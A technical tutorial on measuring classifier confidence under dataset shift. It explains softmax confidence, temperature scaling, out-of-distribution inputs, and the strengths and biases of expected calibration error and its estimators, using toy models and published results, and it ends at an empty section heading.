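# Evaluating predictive uncertainty under dataset shift: expected calibration error, maximum-confidence statistics and AUROC

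## Confidence, errors and dataset shift

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or medical scans into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from training examples that carry the correct class, or label. With each prediction, the network also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, which people and other systems may act on. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network cannot tell with confidence whether an obstruction is ahead, and a diagnostic system should hand the patient over to a doctor when its confidence in a diagnosis is low.

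Neither arrangement works if confidence stays high when the network is wrong. Errors tend to increase under dataset shift, which is any difference in distribution between the training data and the data the classifier is tested or used on. An everyday example, from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Some shift is normal because the training set stays fixed while the world changes, and confidence should drop when accuracy does.

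Researchers use three families of metric to test whether a model's confidence remains reliable under dataset shift. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. Maximum-confidence statistics average the confidence over errors or over unfamiliar inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks one group of inputs above another. These metrics can rank two models differently, even though all of them are calculated from the same confidence values.

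### From logits to confidence

For a problem with K classes, the last layer of the network produces K numbers, one per class, known as logits. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, so it cannot serve as a probability. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all K classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the K results add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts the first class with confidence 0.67.

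Since the probabilities add up to 1, the largest can never fall below 1/K, as Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. A ten-class model therefore has a confidence of at least 0.10, even when an input belongs to none of its classes. The closest it can come to expressing "none of these" is to spread its probability evenly, which it seldom does in practice. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) established maximum softmax probability as the baseline score for both tasks in its title. It attributes the frequent high values to the fast growth of the exponential function. In the example above, raising the top logit from 2 to 4 lifts the confidence from 0.67 to 0.94.

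Confidence is the output of a formula, but people want it to be the probability that the prediction is correct, which is how Valdenegro-Toro (2026) interprets it in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. For Guo and colleagues, this means that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy in this way at every confidence level. Calibration has to be measured over many predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong. It depends on both the model and the data, so a calibrated model can become miscalibrated when the data change.

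Ordinary training does not guarantee calibration either. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. According to Guo and colleagues, once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can lower this loss further only by raising its confidence. This high confidence carries over to new examples, where the network makes more mistakes than its confidence implies.

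### Temperature scaling

The commonest repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive constant T, the temperature, before the softmax:

confidence at temperature T = maxₖ [ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T) ]

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature flattens them and lowers the confidence, which approaches 1/K as T grows. A lower temperature sharpens them and raises the confidence, which approaches 1 as T nears zero. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.67 at T = 1, 0.51 at T = 2 and 0.87 at T = 0.5.

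To find T, the developer freezes the trained network and runs it on labelled examples not used in training. An optimiser then finds the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on those examples, which is the same loss used in training. The developer uses this T for every later input. Guo and colleagues tried this on an overconfident 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. Temperature scaling reduced the network's ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3.

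Some networks are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their confidence implies. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this in the three newer image networks they examined in *Beyond Overconfidence*. Temperature scaling can also correct underconfidence. For one of the three networks, ConvNeXt, it reduced ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. Both results are for test data from the same distribution as the examples used to set T, and good calibration on such data may not survive a shift.

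Dividing all the logits of an input by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest. The predicted class therefore stays the same, and so does accuracy. It is tempting to add that the ranking of inputs by confidence also stays the same, and with two classes it does. With three or more it can change, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show with a pair of three-class inputs:

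| Input | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input has two runner-up classes, each with a logit one unit below that of the top class. The second has one runner-up close to the top class and a third class far below. As the temperature rises, both of the first input's runners-up gain probability, while the second input's close runner-up has little left to gain, so the first input loses confidence faster. Above about T = 1.72, the second input has the higher confidence.

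Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because the two patterns of logits have to match closely at some temperature. That may understate the effect a little, since a pair changes places whenever its crossing point lies between 1 and the fitted T, and they cite experiments in which temperature scaling slightly improved the ranking. Still, temperature scaling usually changes the order of the confidence values very little, though it can change the values a great deal.

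### Shifted inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of dataset shift that call for different tests. Several of the networks tested in the paper were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. A classifier like these can illustrate both kinds of shift.

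A shifted input looks different from the training data but still belongs to one of the classes the classifier was trained on. For example, a blurred photograph of a cat still belongs to the class "cat". The classifier can label it correctly, but is likely to do so less often as the blur increases.

In the other situation, the true label is not among the classifier's classes. If the same classifier is given a house number from a street photograph, it still classifies it as an animal or a vehicle, because softmax divides all the probability among the classes it has. Such an input is called out-of-distribution (OOD), and every prediction on it is wrong.

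A shift can occur without changing how any single input looks. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a patient with a cough and cold-like symptoms, which caused little worry before the COVID-19 pandemic but a good deal during it, because the likely diagnosis had changed. If the classifier's classes include both diagnoses, such a patient counts as a shifted input.

Authors define "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts any test data whose distribution differs from that of the training data, including blurred images of cats. Valdenegro-Toro also uses the term broadly, and would apply it to a cat of a breed missing from the training set. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on OOD detection, counts only new classes as OOD, because a classifier should cope with altered images of the classes it knows. The narrow sense applies below. It is practical because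 it separates inputs the classifier could have labelled correctly from those it could not. Results that two papers report as "OOD" are comparable only if both papers tested the same kind of input.

Even in the narrow sense, OOD inputs vary in difficulty. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears. An ape of an unfamiliar breed is a shifted input, since "ape" is still the correct answer. A meerkat is OOD but still an animal, which the literature calls near-OOD. A house number is unrelated to the task, so it is far-OOD.

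Metrics that depend on knowing which predictions were right need labels, so ECE, the mean confidence on errors and the AUROC for detecting errors all require the true class of every input. Researchers often get labels for shifted inputs without paying for them by corrupting images they have already labelled, since blurring a picture of a cat does not change what it shows. A company that wants the same figures for its product's live data has to pay someone to label a sample.

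OOD inputs have no correct class, so Ovadia and colleagues report only quantities that depend on the predictions, such as mean confidence. The AUROC for detecting OOD inputs also requires knowing whether each input came from the familiar data or the OOD set, but it needs no class labels. An evaluator may instead count every OOD prediction as an error and pool it with the ordinary mistakes, but the result then depends on how many OOD inputs the evaluator included.

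### Three questions about confidence

ECE measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, so that predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct 80% of the time. The error AUROC measures whether errors get lower confidence than correct answers. The mean confidence on errors gives only half of that comparison because it leaves out the correct answers. The OOD AUROC measures whether unfamiliar inputs get lower confidence than familiar ones, while the mean OOD confidence describes only the unfamiliar inputs.

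Whether confidence scores must be calibrated or only ranked correctly depends on how they are used. Suppose a clinic sends a radiologist the 20% of scans on which its model is least confident. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would select the same scans. If a doctor instead weighs a confidence of 0.8 against the risk of an operation, the value itself has to be right. Jaeger and colleagues argue that calibration and ranking are independent requirements, so a score can satisfy either one and fail the other. They add that any procedure that only separates high confidence from low does not need calibration, because the developer can choose the cut-off from validation data.

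Detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs are also separate abilities, although a deployed system usually needs both. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) recommends rejecting misclassified and OOD inputs together, since both are sources of failure. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) tested methods on a wide range of scan types and image sizes and found that those with a record of better calibration or better OOD detection did not necessarily do better at spotting errors on familiar data.

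### Three toy models

The following invented example is small enough to work out every metric by hand. Three models each choose among the same ten classes. Each model receives ten inputs from the known classes, getting six right and four wrong, and then five OOD inputs. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model gives the same confidence to every input within a group.

| Group of inputs | Number | Model A | Model B | Model C |
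|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes, prediction right | 6 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Known classes, prediction wrong | 4 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| OOD, no right answer available | 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

All the confidence values are above 0.10, the lowest possible maximum softmax probability for ten classes, so a softmax classifier could produce any of them. The three models each have 60% accuracy on the known classes and differ only in their confidence. The question is which model's confidence best indicates when its predictions are wrong.

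## Expected calibration error: how it is computed and what it hides

According to Valdenegro-Toro, expected calibration error (ECE) is still the calibration metric that scientific papers usually report.

To define it exactly, imagine running the classifier on an unlimited supply of labelled inputs. At each confidence value c, some share of the predictions would be correct. A plot of this share against c is the model's calibration curve, and for a perfectly calibrated model the share always equals c. ECE is the average distance between the two:

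ECE = E[ |P(correct | confidence = c) − c| ]

The symbol E stands for the average over all the confidence values the model gives, so frequent values count for more than rare ones.

A real test set cannot supply the probability inside this formula. Confidence has many decimal places, so perhaps only one test image has a confidence of 0.8137, and accuracy on one image is either 0 or 1. Evaluators therefore sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence, often ten to twenty intervals of equal width, and compare averages:

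binned ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, acc(b) is the share of predictions in bin b that are correct, and conf(b) is the mean confidence of all predictions in the bin. Papers use the name ECE for both formulas, so below, "population ECE" means the quantity defined on unlimited data and "binned ECE" means its estimate.

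### ECE of the toy models

The calculation for the three toy models uses only the ten inputs from known classes, since the five OOD inputs have no right answer. With ten equal-width bins, it looks like this:

| Model | Bin | Predictions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6–0.7 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8–0.9 | 4 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.340 |
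| B | 0.9–1.0 | 6 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.3–0.4 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.344 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0 for model A, 0.346 for B and 0.256 for C, so A looks perfectly calibrated and B looks the worst. Valdenegro-Toro suggests that risk-averse users also look at the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. For model B this is 0.85.

With twenty bins, model C drops behind model B, although none of its predictions has changed. Model B's two groups were already in separate bins, so its ECE stays at 0.346. Model C's correct predictions, with confidence 0.32, now fall in the bin from 0.30 to 0.35, and its errors, with confidence 0.38, fall in the bin from 0.35 to 0.40. The gaps are 0.68 and 0.38, so model C's ECE is 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.38 = 0.56.

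A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Each bin appears as one bar or point. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The ECE is the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by bin size.

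In a reliability diagram, model A has a single point on the diagonal. Model B has one point almost on it and another far below, at confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0. Model C has one point moderately above the diagonal with ten bins, but with twenty it has one at the very top of the diagram and one at the very bottom. The diagram shows whether accuracy is above or below confidence in each bin, which the ECE loses by taking absolute values. It should also show the number of predictions in each bin, because a bin of three otherwise looks the same size as a bin of three thousand.

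### A constant confidence can score zero

Model A gets its perfect score by giving every input a confidence of 0.60 and being right 60% of the time. Its confidence is accurate on average but useless for telling a right answer from a wrong one. In a two-class example from *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019), a model that outputs 0.5 for every image is perfectly calibrated on a set that is half dogs and half cats. According to *h-calibration* (2025), spreading the probability evenly over the ten classes of CIFAR-10 also counts as calibrated.

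This problem appeared in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026), which tested 21 kinds of model on two-class problems with tabular data. One was a baseline that ignores the input and always outputs the class frequencies from the training data. It had the best average rank on ECI, a calibration measure of the same family as ECE. On log-loss, which also rewards a model for separating the classes, only three other models tended to do worse than the baseline.

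Replacing every confidence with the model's overall accuracy would bring its ECE close to zero, so a low ECE is of little use without a measure of discrimination. This constant confidence also keeps ECE low only while accuracy stays the same, and a shift in the data can easily change accuracy.

### Errors that cancel

With ten bins, Model C had an expected calibration error of 0.256 because its correct and wrong predictions fell in the same bin. The correct predictions were underconfident by 0.68 and the wrong ones overconfident by 0.38, so averaging them partly cancelled the errors.

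Binning can hide large calibration errors because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any set of bins, and any model whose output varies continuously, some data distribution gives a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. In their construction, the model is very overconfident on half of each bin and very underconfident on the other half. They also prove that with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured error, because averaging within a bin can cancel errors but not create them.

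Finer bins reveal this kind of cancellation, but not cancellation between subgroups that share the same confidence. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to its predictions on 500 daytime and 500 night-time photographs, and gets 95% of the daytime ones and 65% of the night-time ones right. Its overall accuracy at that confidence is 80%, so even the population ECE is zero. But the model is badly overconfident at night, and an evaluator will discover this only by computing ECE separately for day and night.

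*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes how a neural network that is calibrated on average is often overconfident on inputs far from its training data and underconfident on inputs close to it. Temperature scaling cannot correct both errors, because a single temperature shifts confidence in the same direction on every input.

### The classes that ECE ignores

The usual ECE uses only the probability of the predicted class. Model A gives its top class a probability of 0.60 and could divide the other 0.40 among the remaining nine classes in any way without changing its ECE.

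Those other probabilities can matter. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The doctor needs the 10% to be right as well. Per-class calibration error includes these probabilities. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, bins the probabilities for that class, and averages the resulting errors over the classes.

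Recalibrating a network can reduce its ECE much more than it reduces the calibration error calculated class by class. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) reports an example from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of held-out examples in the same bin, reduced the network's ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but reduced the class-by-class error by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. Histogram binning adjusts exactly the quantity that ECE measures, so ECE overstated the improvement.

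With 1,000 classes, nearly all the probabilities are close to zero, and they can dominate the average in a per-class measure. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

### How the bins change the answer

Neural networks tend to be very confident, so most of their predictions have confidences near the top of the range. With equal-width bins, one or two bins determine nearly the whole score, as Nixon and colleagues note, and the others hold few or no predictions.

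The measured error also depends on the number of bins. Kumar and colleagues measured the calibration error of a recalibrated ImageNet network on 25,000 images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, and at least twice as high with more bins. Their measure squares the gaps before averaging, but they found the same pattern with ordinary ECE.

Changing the number of bins can change how methods rank. Nixon and colleagues ranked several recalibration methods using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The correlation between rankings averaged 0.37 for equal-width bins and 0.59 for bins holding equal numbers of predictions, where 1 would mean that the order never changed.

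A tiny change in confidence can change ECE substantially. Suppose model A gave 0.601 to the six inputs it classified correctly and 0.599 to the four it got wrong. The bin boundary at 0.6 would now separate the two groups, and the ten-bin ECE would rise from 0 to 0.479. Yet the model would arguably be better, because every correct answer would now have a higher confidence than every error.

The population ECE makes the same kind of jump, so bin boundaries are not the only cause. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one always in class 0 and the other always in class 1. A model that gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 on both inputs has an ECE of zero. If that probability rises by a tiny amount on the class 1 input and falls by a tiny amount on the class 0 input, the ECE jumps to almost 0.5.

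### Small samples make calibrated models look miscalibrated

Model A's ECE of zero involves some luck. Suppose that a classifier really is right 60% of the time at a confidence of 0.60. In a test of ten inputs, it will get exactly six right only about one time in four. Otherwise it will get five, seven or some other number right, and its ECE will be above zero. Too many correct answers and too few both count as positive gaps, so repeated tests do not average out to zero:

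| Inputs in the test | Average ECE of the calibrated classifier |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.120 |
| 100 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 |

More bins make this worse because each bin holds fewer predictions. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate the effect for a calibrated two-class model whose outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K equal-width bins and n inputs, where n is well above K, the average squared gap is about K/(6n). For 15 bins and 200 inputs, this is 0.0125, or a typical gap of 0.11. For 10,000 inputs, the typical gap is 0.016 with 15 bins and 0.05 with 150.

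Wide bins thus make ECE too low by hiding miscalibration, while small samples make it too high by adding noise. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also observes these opposite errors in the two-class case. When ECE rises with the number of bins, the ECE values alone don't show whether the increase comes from real miscalibration that the narrower bins reveal or from noise due to fewer samples per bin.

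Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied the bias by simulation. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten real image classifiers, generated artificial test sets from the curves, and compared the estimates with the known true error. The upward bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem because developers use the metric to confirm that calibration has succeeded. In a separate simulation, detecting a miscalibration of 2% required more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, only a miscalibration above 10% could be detected reliably.

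The bias also affects the choice of recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues used the standard ECE to choose among three methods for each of the ten classifiers. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers.

### What no estimator can guarantee

A better formula cannot remove the problem entirely. Chatterjee and Barber state the limit for two-class models and the squared version of ECE, and results for two classes carry over to the confidence of any classifier, with "correct" and "wrong" as the two classes. For any method of estimating the error from n labelled examples, and any model whose outputs cover an interval around a value c, there is a data distribution for which the method's average estimate is off by at least c(1 − c)/2, however large n is. At c = 0.5 this is 0.125.

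For example, a model's confidences might all lie very close to 0.5. If each prediction has an even chance of being correct, the model is calibrated and its squared ECE is about 0. But if each prediction is correct exactly when a distant decimal digit of its confidence is even, the squared ECE is about 0.25. No two test inputs share a confidence, so in both cases the evaluator sees half the predictions correct, with no visible pattern. An estimate of 0.125 minimizes the worst-case error, but it is still off by 0.125 in either case. A larger sample might reveal the pattern, but the same construction with a later digit would hide it again.

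The result means that nobody can put a margin of error on an ECE estimate from the sample size alone. For any one fixed model, an estimate can still converge to the true value as data accumulate, and Chatterjee and Barber prove that theirs does. However, the evaluator cannot know in advance how much data will be enough.

Real calibration curves are also unlikely to depend on distant decimal places. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that ECE can be bounded from above if the curve's total rise and fall has a known limit. A curve that only rises meets this condition, and it is reasonable to expect such a curve from a trained classifier. A developer unwilling to assume this can add a little random noise to the model's outputs, which forces the curve to be smooth. In the paper's tests on three tasks, noise with a width of about 0.016 hardly affected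 how well the models separated the classes.

Ciosek and colleagues needed around ten million labelled examples to certify the calibration error to within one or two hundredths. Ordinary binned ECE needs far fewer examples and was highly competitive on three of their four artificial calibration curves. On the fourth, its estimation error stayed large however much data they added.

### Better estimators and what they cost

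The simplest change is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions and so are narrower where predictions are concentrated. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-mass bins than with equal-width ones for every binned estimator they tried. However, the bin boundaries depend on the model, so two models no longer have the same bins, and a bin in a sparse region may be wide enough for opposite errors to cancel. With two bins of five predictions each, model C's ECE is 0.424, a third value for the same ten predictions.

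Roelofs and colleagues choose the number of bins with a monotonic sweep. They start with one equal-mass bin and add more for as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They reason that higher confidence should go with higher accuracy, so a drop probably means that the bins have become too small. This version of ECE picked the same recalibration method as their best estimate in seven of the ten cases, while the standard ECE did so in three. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) uses the sweep for all its calibration measurements on 30 language models.

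The sweep fails if true accuracy falls as confidence rises. For model C, two bins would have accuracies of 1.0 and 0.2, so the sweep stops at one bin and returns 0.256, less than half of the error. Roelofs and colleagues exclude dataset shift when they argue that accuracy rises with confidence, so the assumption is least secure under shift.

**Debiasing.** Another approach is to estimate how much of the squared gap in each bin comes from sampling noise, and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of examples this needs grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than linearly. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, debiasing performed better than the sweep on perfectly calibrated models but worse on realistic, miscalibrated ones.

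Subtracting the estimated noise can make the debiased error negative. Model A's squared gap is 0 and its estimated noise is 0.6 × 0.4 / 9 = 0.027, so its debiased error is −0.027, which an evaluator would report as 0. Debiasing also does not correct for cancellation within bins.

**Kernel smoothing.** A kernel estimator uses no bins. It estimates the accuracy at each confidence from all the predictions, giving more weight to those with similar confidence, which removes the jumps at bin boundaries. The version by Chidambaram and colleagues adds random noise to the logits so that the score changes gradually as the model changes. The evaluator has to choose how widely to smooth, and the result describes a slightly smoothed version of the model. A poor choice can make the estimate very inaccurate. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one kernel estimator had the least bias of all the estimators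 on perfectly calibrated models but by far the most on realistic ones.

The variational estimator in *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measures miscalibration by trying to correct it. It splits the test data into five parts and trains a recalibrator on four of them to predict the true probability from the model's output. Each prediction in the fifth part then gets a score. If the recalibrator's estimate is above the model's confidence, the score is the outcome (1 if the prediction is correct, 0 if it is wrong) minus the confidence. If the estimate is below the confidence, the score is the confidence minus the outcome. The procedure repeats until each part has been held out once, and the average score is the estimate of miscalibration.

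With enough predictions like model C's, the recalibrator would mark 0.32 as too low and 0.38 as too high. The correct predictions would score 0.68 and the wrong ones 0.38, for an average of 0.56 without using bins. If the recalibrator gets the direction wrong, the score falls. The estimate therefore cannot exceed the true error on average, though it may in a single test. The same procedure can measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

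Berta and colleagues compared estimators on 176 two-class classifiers, using simulated labels so that they knew the true calibration error. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated it in 69% to 98% of tests, while versions of the variational estimator did so in 13% to 34%. The default variational estimator only tied in accuracy with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-mass bins. It was clearly better than every other estimator on problems with more than two classes, where it measured the calibration of all the class probabilities together, but it still typically recovered only about 72% of the true error. It also requires training extra models, which takes one to three seconds per 1,000 examples on a laptop.

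**The ranking-based measure.** Chatterjee and Barber sort the predictions by confidence and compare each with its neighbour. If rᵢ is the outcome of the i-th prediction (1 or 0) minus its confidence, their measure is

rankECE = (1/n) × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₙ₋₁rₙ)

Neighbours have almost the same confidence. If the model is calibrated there, their differences are positive or negative at random, and the products average to zero. If the model is overconfident or underconfident there, their differences tend to have the same sign, so the products tend to be positive.

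If model C's confidences varied very slightly, so that no two were equal, its rankECE would be 0.249, compared with a true squared ECE of 0.335 and a ten-bin value of 0.066. RankECE has no settings to choose, and on average it never exceeds the true squared ECE. In tests on four language models that classify product reviews, it came closer to the reference value than binned estimates did. Ten fixed bins worked well for two of the models and inconsistently for the others. The reference value was itself a debiased binned estimate, computed from 50,000 reviews.

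The measure still misses swings in the calibration curve that are as narrow as the spacing between neighbouring confidences. It is also a squared quantity, which is harder to interpret than an average gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Why ECE remains in use

Binned ECE is still used despite these criticisms, partly because it is easy to understand. A value of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average, and a reliability diagram shows at which confidence levels they differ. Ciosek and colleagues criticize binning but prefer the average absolute gap to squared versions because it is easier to understand. They add that this gap puts an upper limit on how far miscalibration can distort the expected results of decisions based on the model's probabilities.

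The worst theoretical failures may also be rare in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues compared binned ECE with their smoothed version for various networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found nearly identical values. They suggest that noise in the data and in training keeps real models away from the points where ECE jumps. This result eases concerns about jumps and bin boundaries, but does not address the problems with constant predictors or subgroups.

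A large ECE is also more reliable than a small one. Binning can hide errors but not create them, so only sampling noise can inflate the score. An evaluator can estimate this noise by keeping the model's confidences, repeatedly simulating outcomes that are correct with those probabilities, and computing the ECE each time. For model B's ten confidences, a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.07 on average. Model B's 0.346 is far higher, so its overconfidence is very probably real. For model A, the same check gives 0.12, so ten inputs are too few to distinguish its score of zero from moderate miscalibration.

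### Choices to fix before computing ECE

Since many settings affect the result, an evaluator should choose them before seeing any scores. The test examples should be separate from those used to fit the temperature or any other correction. All the models in a comparison should be tested on the same number of examples, because the upward bias depends on that number.

The evaluator must also decide whether to check only the predicted class or every class, and whether to average absolute or squared gaps. Nixon and colleagues recommend squared gaps, which give more weight to large errors, while Ciosek and colleagues prefer absolute gaps. Papers call both versions ECE, but their values can't be compared directly. Model B, for example, scores 0.346 with absolute gaps and 0.54 with the square root of the average squared gap.

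The evidence favours bins of equal mass over bins of equal width. Fifteen bins is a common choice, and repeating the calculation with, say, 10 and 30 shows whether the ranking of the models depends on the number. If it does, the evaluator can use an estimator without bins. Any subgroups that matter, such as night-time images or scans from a particular hospital, need their own ECE and enough labelled examples to measure it. The report should give each ECE beside the model's accuracy, the simulated ECE of a calibrated model and a measure of discrimination, so that readers do not mistake a constant confidence like model A's for a good one.

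## Measuring calibration when the data shift

To find out whether a model stays calibrated at a new hospital or in bad weather, an evaluator needs shifted inputs with known labels. The evaluator measures the trained model's ECE on these inputs, without retraining it, and compares that with its ECE on unshifted data.

### Choosing the shifts

Synthetic corruptions, such as blur or noise added to labelled test images, are the easiest source of shifted inputs. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, has five severity levels for each type of corruption. The corruption must not change the correct label. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested networks for satellite images under artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. They left out the artificial cloud for a group of tasks that included marking real clouds, because an added cloud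 would have made the labels wrong.

Natural shifts come from data collected elsewhere, with other equipment or at another time. ImageNet-V2, for example, contains newer photographs gathered by the original ImageNet procedure. Such data are more realistic than synthetic corruptions, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, warn that findings from synthetic corruptions may not hold for natural shifts. However, natural shifts usually change several things at once. The two chest X-ray collections that Roschewitz and colleagues compare differ in their scanners, their patients and the share of patients who are ill, so a rise in ECE between them cannot be traced to a single cause. Synthetic corruptions are therefore a good complement to natural shifts, because they change one thing at a time.

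How a test set was selected can also distort the result. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen because a standard 50-layer network, ResNet-50, misclassified them. A ResNet-50 therefore has very low accuracy on ImageNet-A, and its high ECE there partly reflects the selection.

### Splitting the data and reporting the results

Recalibration should use only unshifted data. Developers rarely have labelled examples of a shift before it happens, so fitting the temperature to shifted images would make the model look better calibrated than it would be in use. Lehmann and colleagues set aside 400 clean images from each classification dataset, fitted the temperature once, and used it for every corruption.

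All versions of an image belong in the same split. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, fitted temperatures on 20% of the ImageNet validation images and removed the corrupted copies of those images from the test data. Otherwise, the test would include pictures that had already influenced the temperatures. A patient may appear in several medical scans, so Roschewitz and colleagues split their main chest X-ray collection by patient.

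Each type and severity of shift needs its own result, because an average over all of them depends on which ones the evaluator included. At severity 3 of 5, the 16 networks tested by Lehmann and colleagues had a mean accuracy of 0.66 under motion blur, 0.34 under cloud and 0.15 under sensor noise. ECE stayed below 0.2 for 13 of the networks under motion blur, but exceeded 0.6 for seven of them under sensor noise. The network with the lowest ECE under cloud, 0.09, ranked only in the middle of the 16 under motion blur.

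These results also show that "severity 3" can mean different amounts of damage for different types of corruption. The damage can also differ between datasets, because Lehmann and colleagues adjusted the cloud and noise to each sensor.

### Why ECE under shift is mostly a confidence gap

The confidence gap is the model's mean confidence minus its accuracy. It is positive for a model that is overconfident on average and negative for one that is underconfident. Using the same bins as for ECE, it can be written as

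confidence gap = Σ_b (n_b / N) × (conf(b) − acc(b))

ECE adds up the same terms after removing their signs. Removing signs can only make a sum larger or leave its size unchanged, so

ECE ≥ |mean confidence − accuracy|

This holds for any choice of bins and also for the population ECE. ECE equals the size of the gap when all bins are overconfident or all are underconfident, because the gap then has no terms of opposite sign to cancel. If some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, ECE exceeds the size of the gap by twice the smaller of total overconfidence and total underconfidence.

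On the ten known-class inputs, toy model B has a mean confidence of 0.934 and an accuracy of 0.60, so the gap is 0.334. Its ECE is 0.346. The bin with the errors contributes 0.340 of overconfidence, and the bin with the correct answers contributes 0.006 of underconfidence. The gap is the difference between these two contributions and ECE is their sum, so nearly all of model B's ECE comes from general overconfidence.

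The gap does not always approximate ECE well. Model C has a gap of −0.256 but an ECE of 0.56 with twenty bins, because large errors in opposite directions cancel in the gap. The size of the gap is therefore a lower bound on ECE.

Under shift, expected calibration error (ECE) is usually close to average confidence minus accuracy, because accuracy tends to fall faster than confidence, which pushes most bins towards overconfidence. Suppose a model is slightly overconfident in every bin on familiar data, with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.88. If a shift lowers accuracy to 0.60 and confidence only to 0.80, and every bin remains overconfident, ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.20. This increase of 0.18 equals the 0.28 fall in accuracy minus the 0.10 fall in confidence. In the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, the confidence gap was positive for almost every network and grew with the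 severity of the shift.

One model can have a lower ECE than another under shift because its confidence responds better to the shift or because its accuracy falls less. Reporting mean confidence and accuracy next to each ECE shows which happened.

### When a shift lowers ECE

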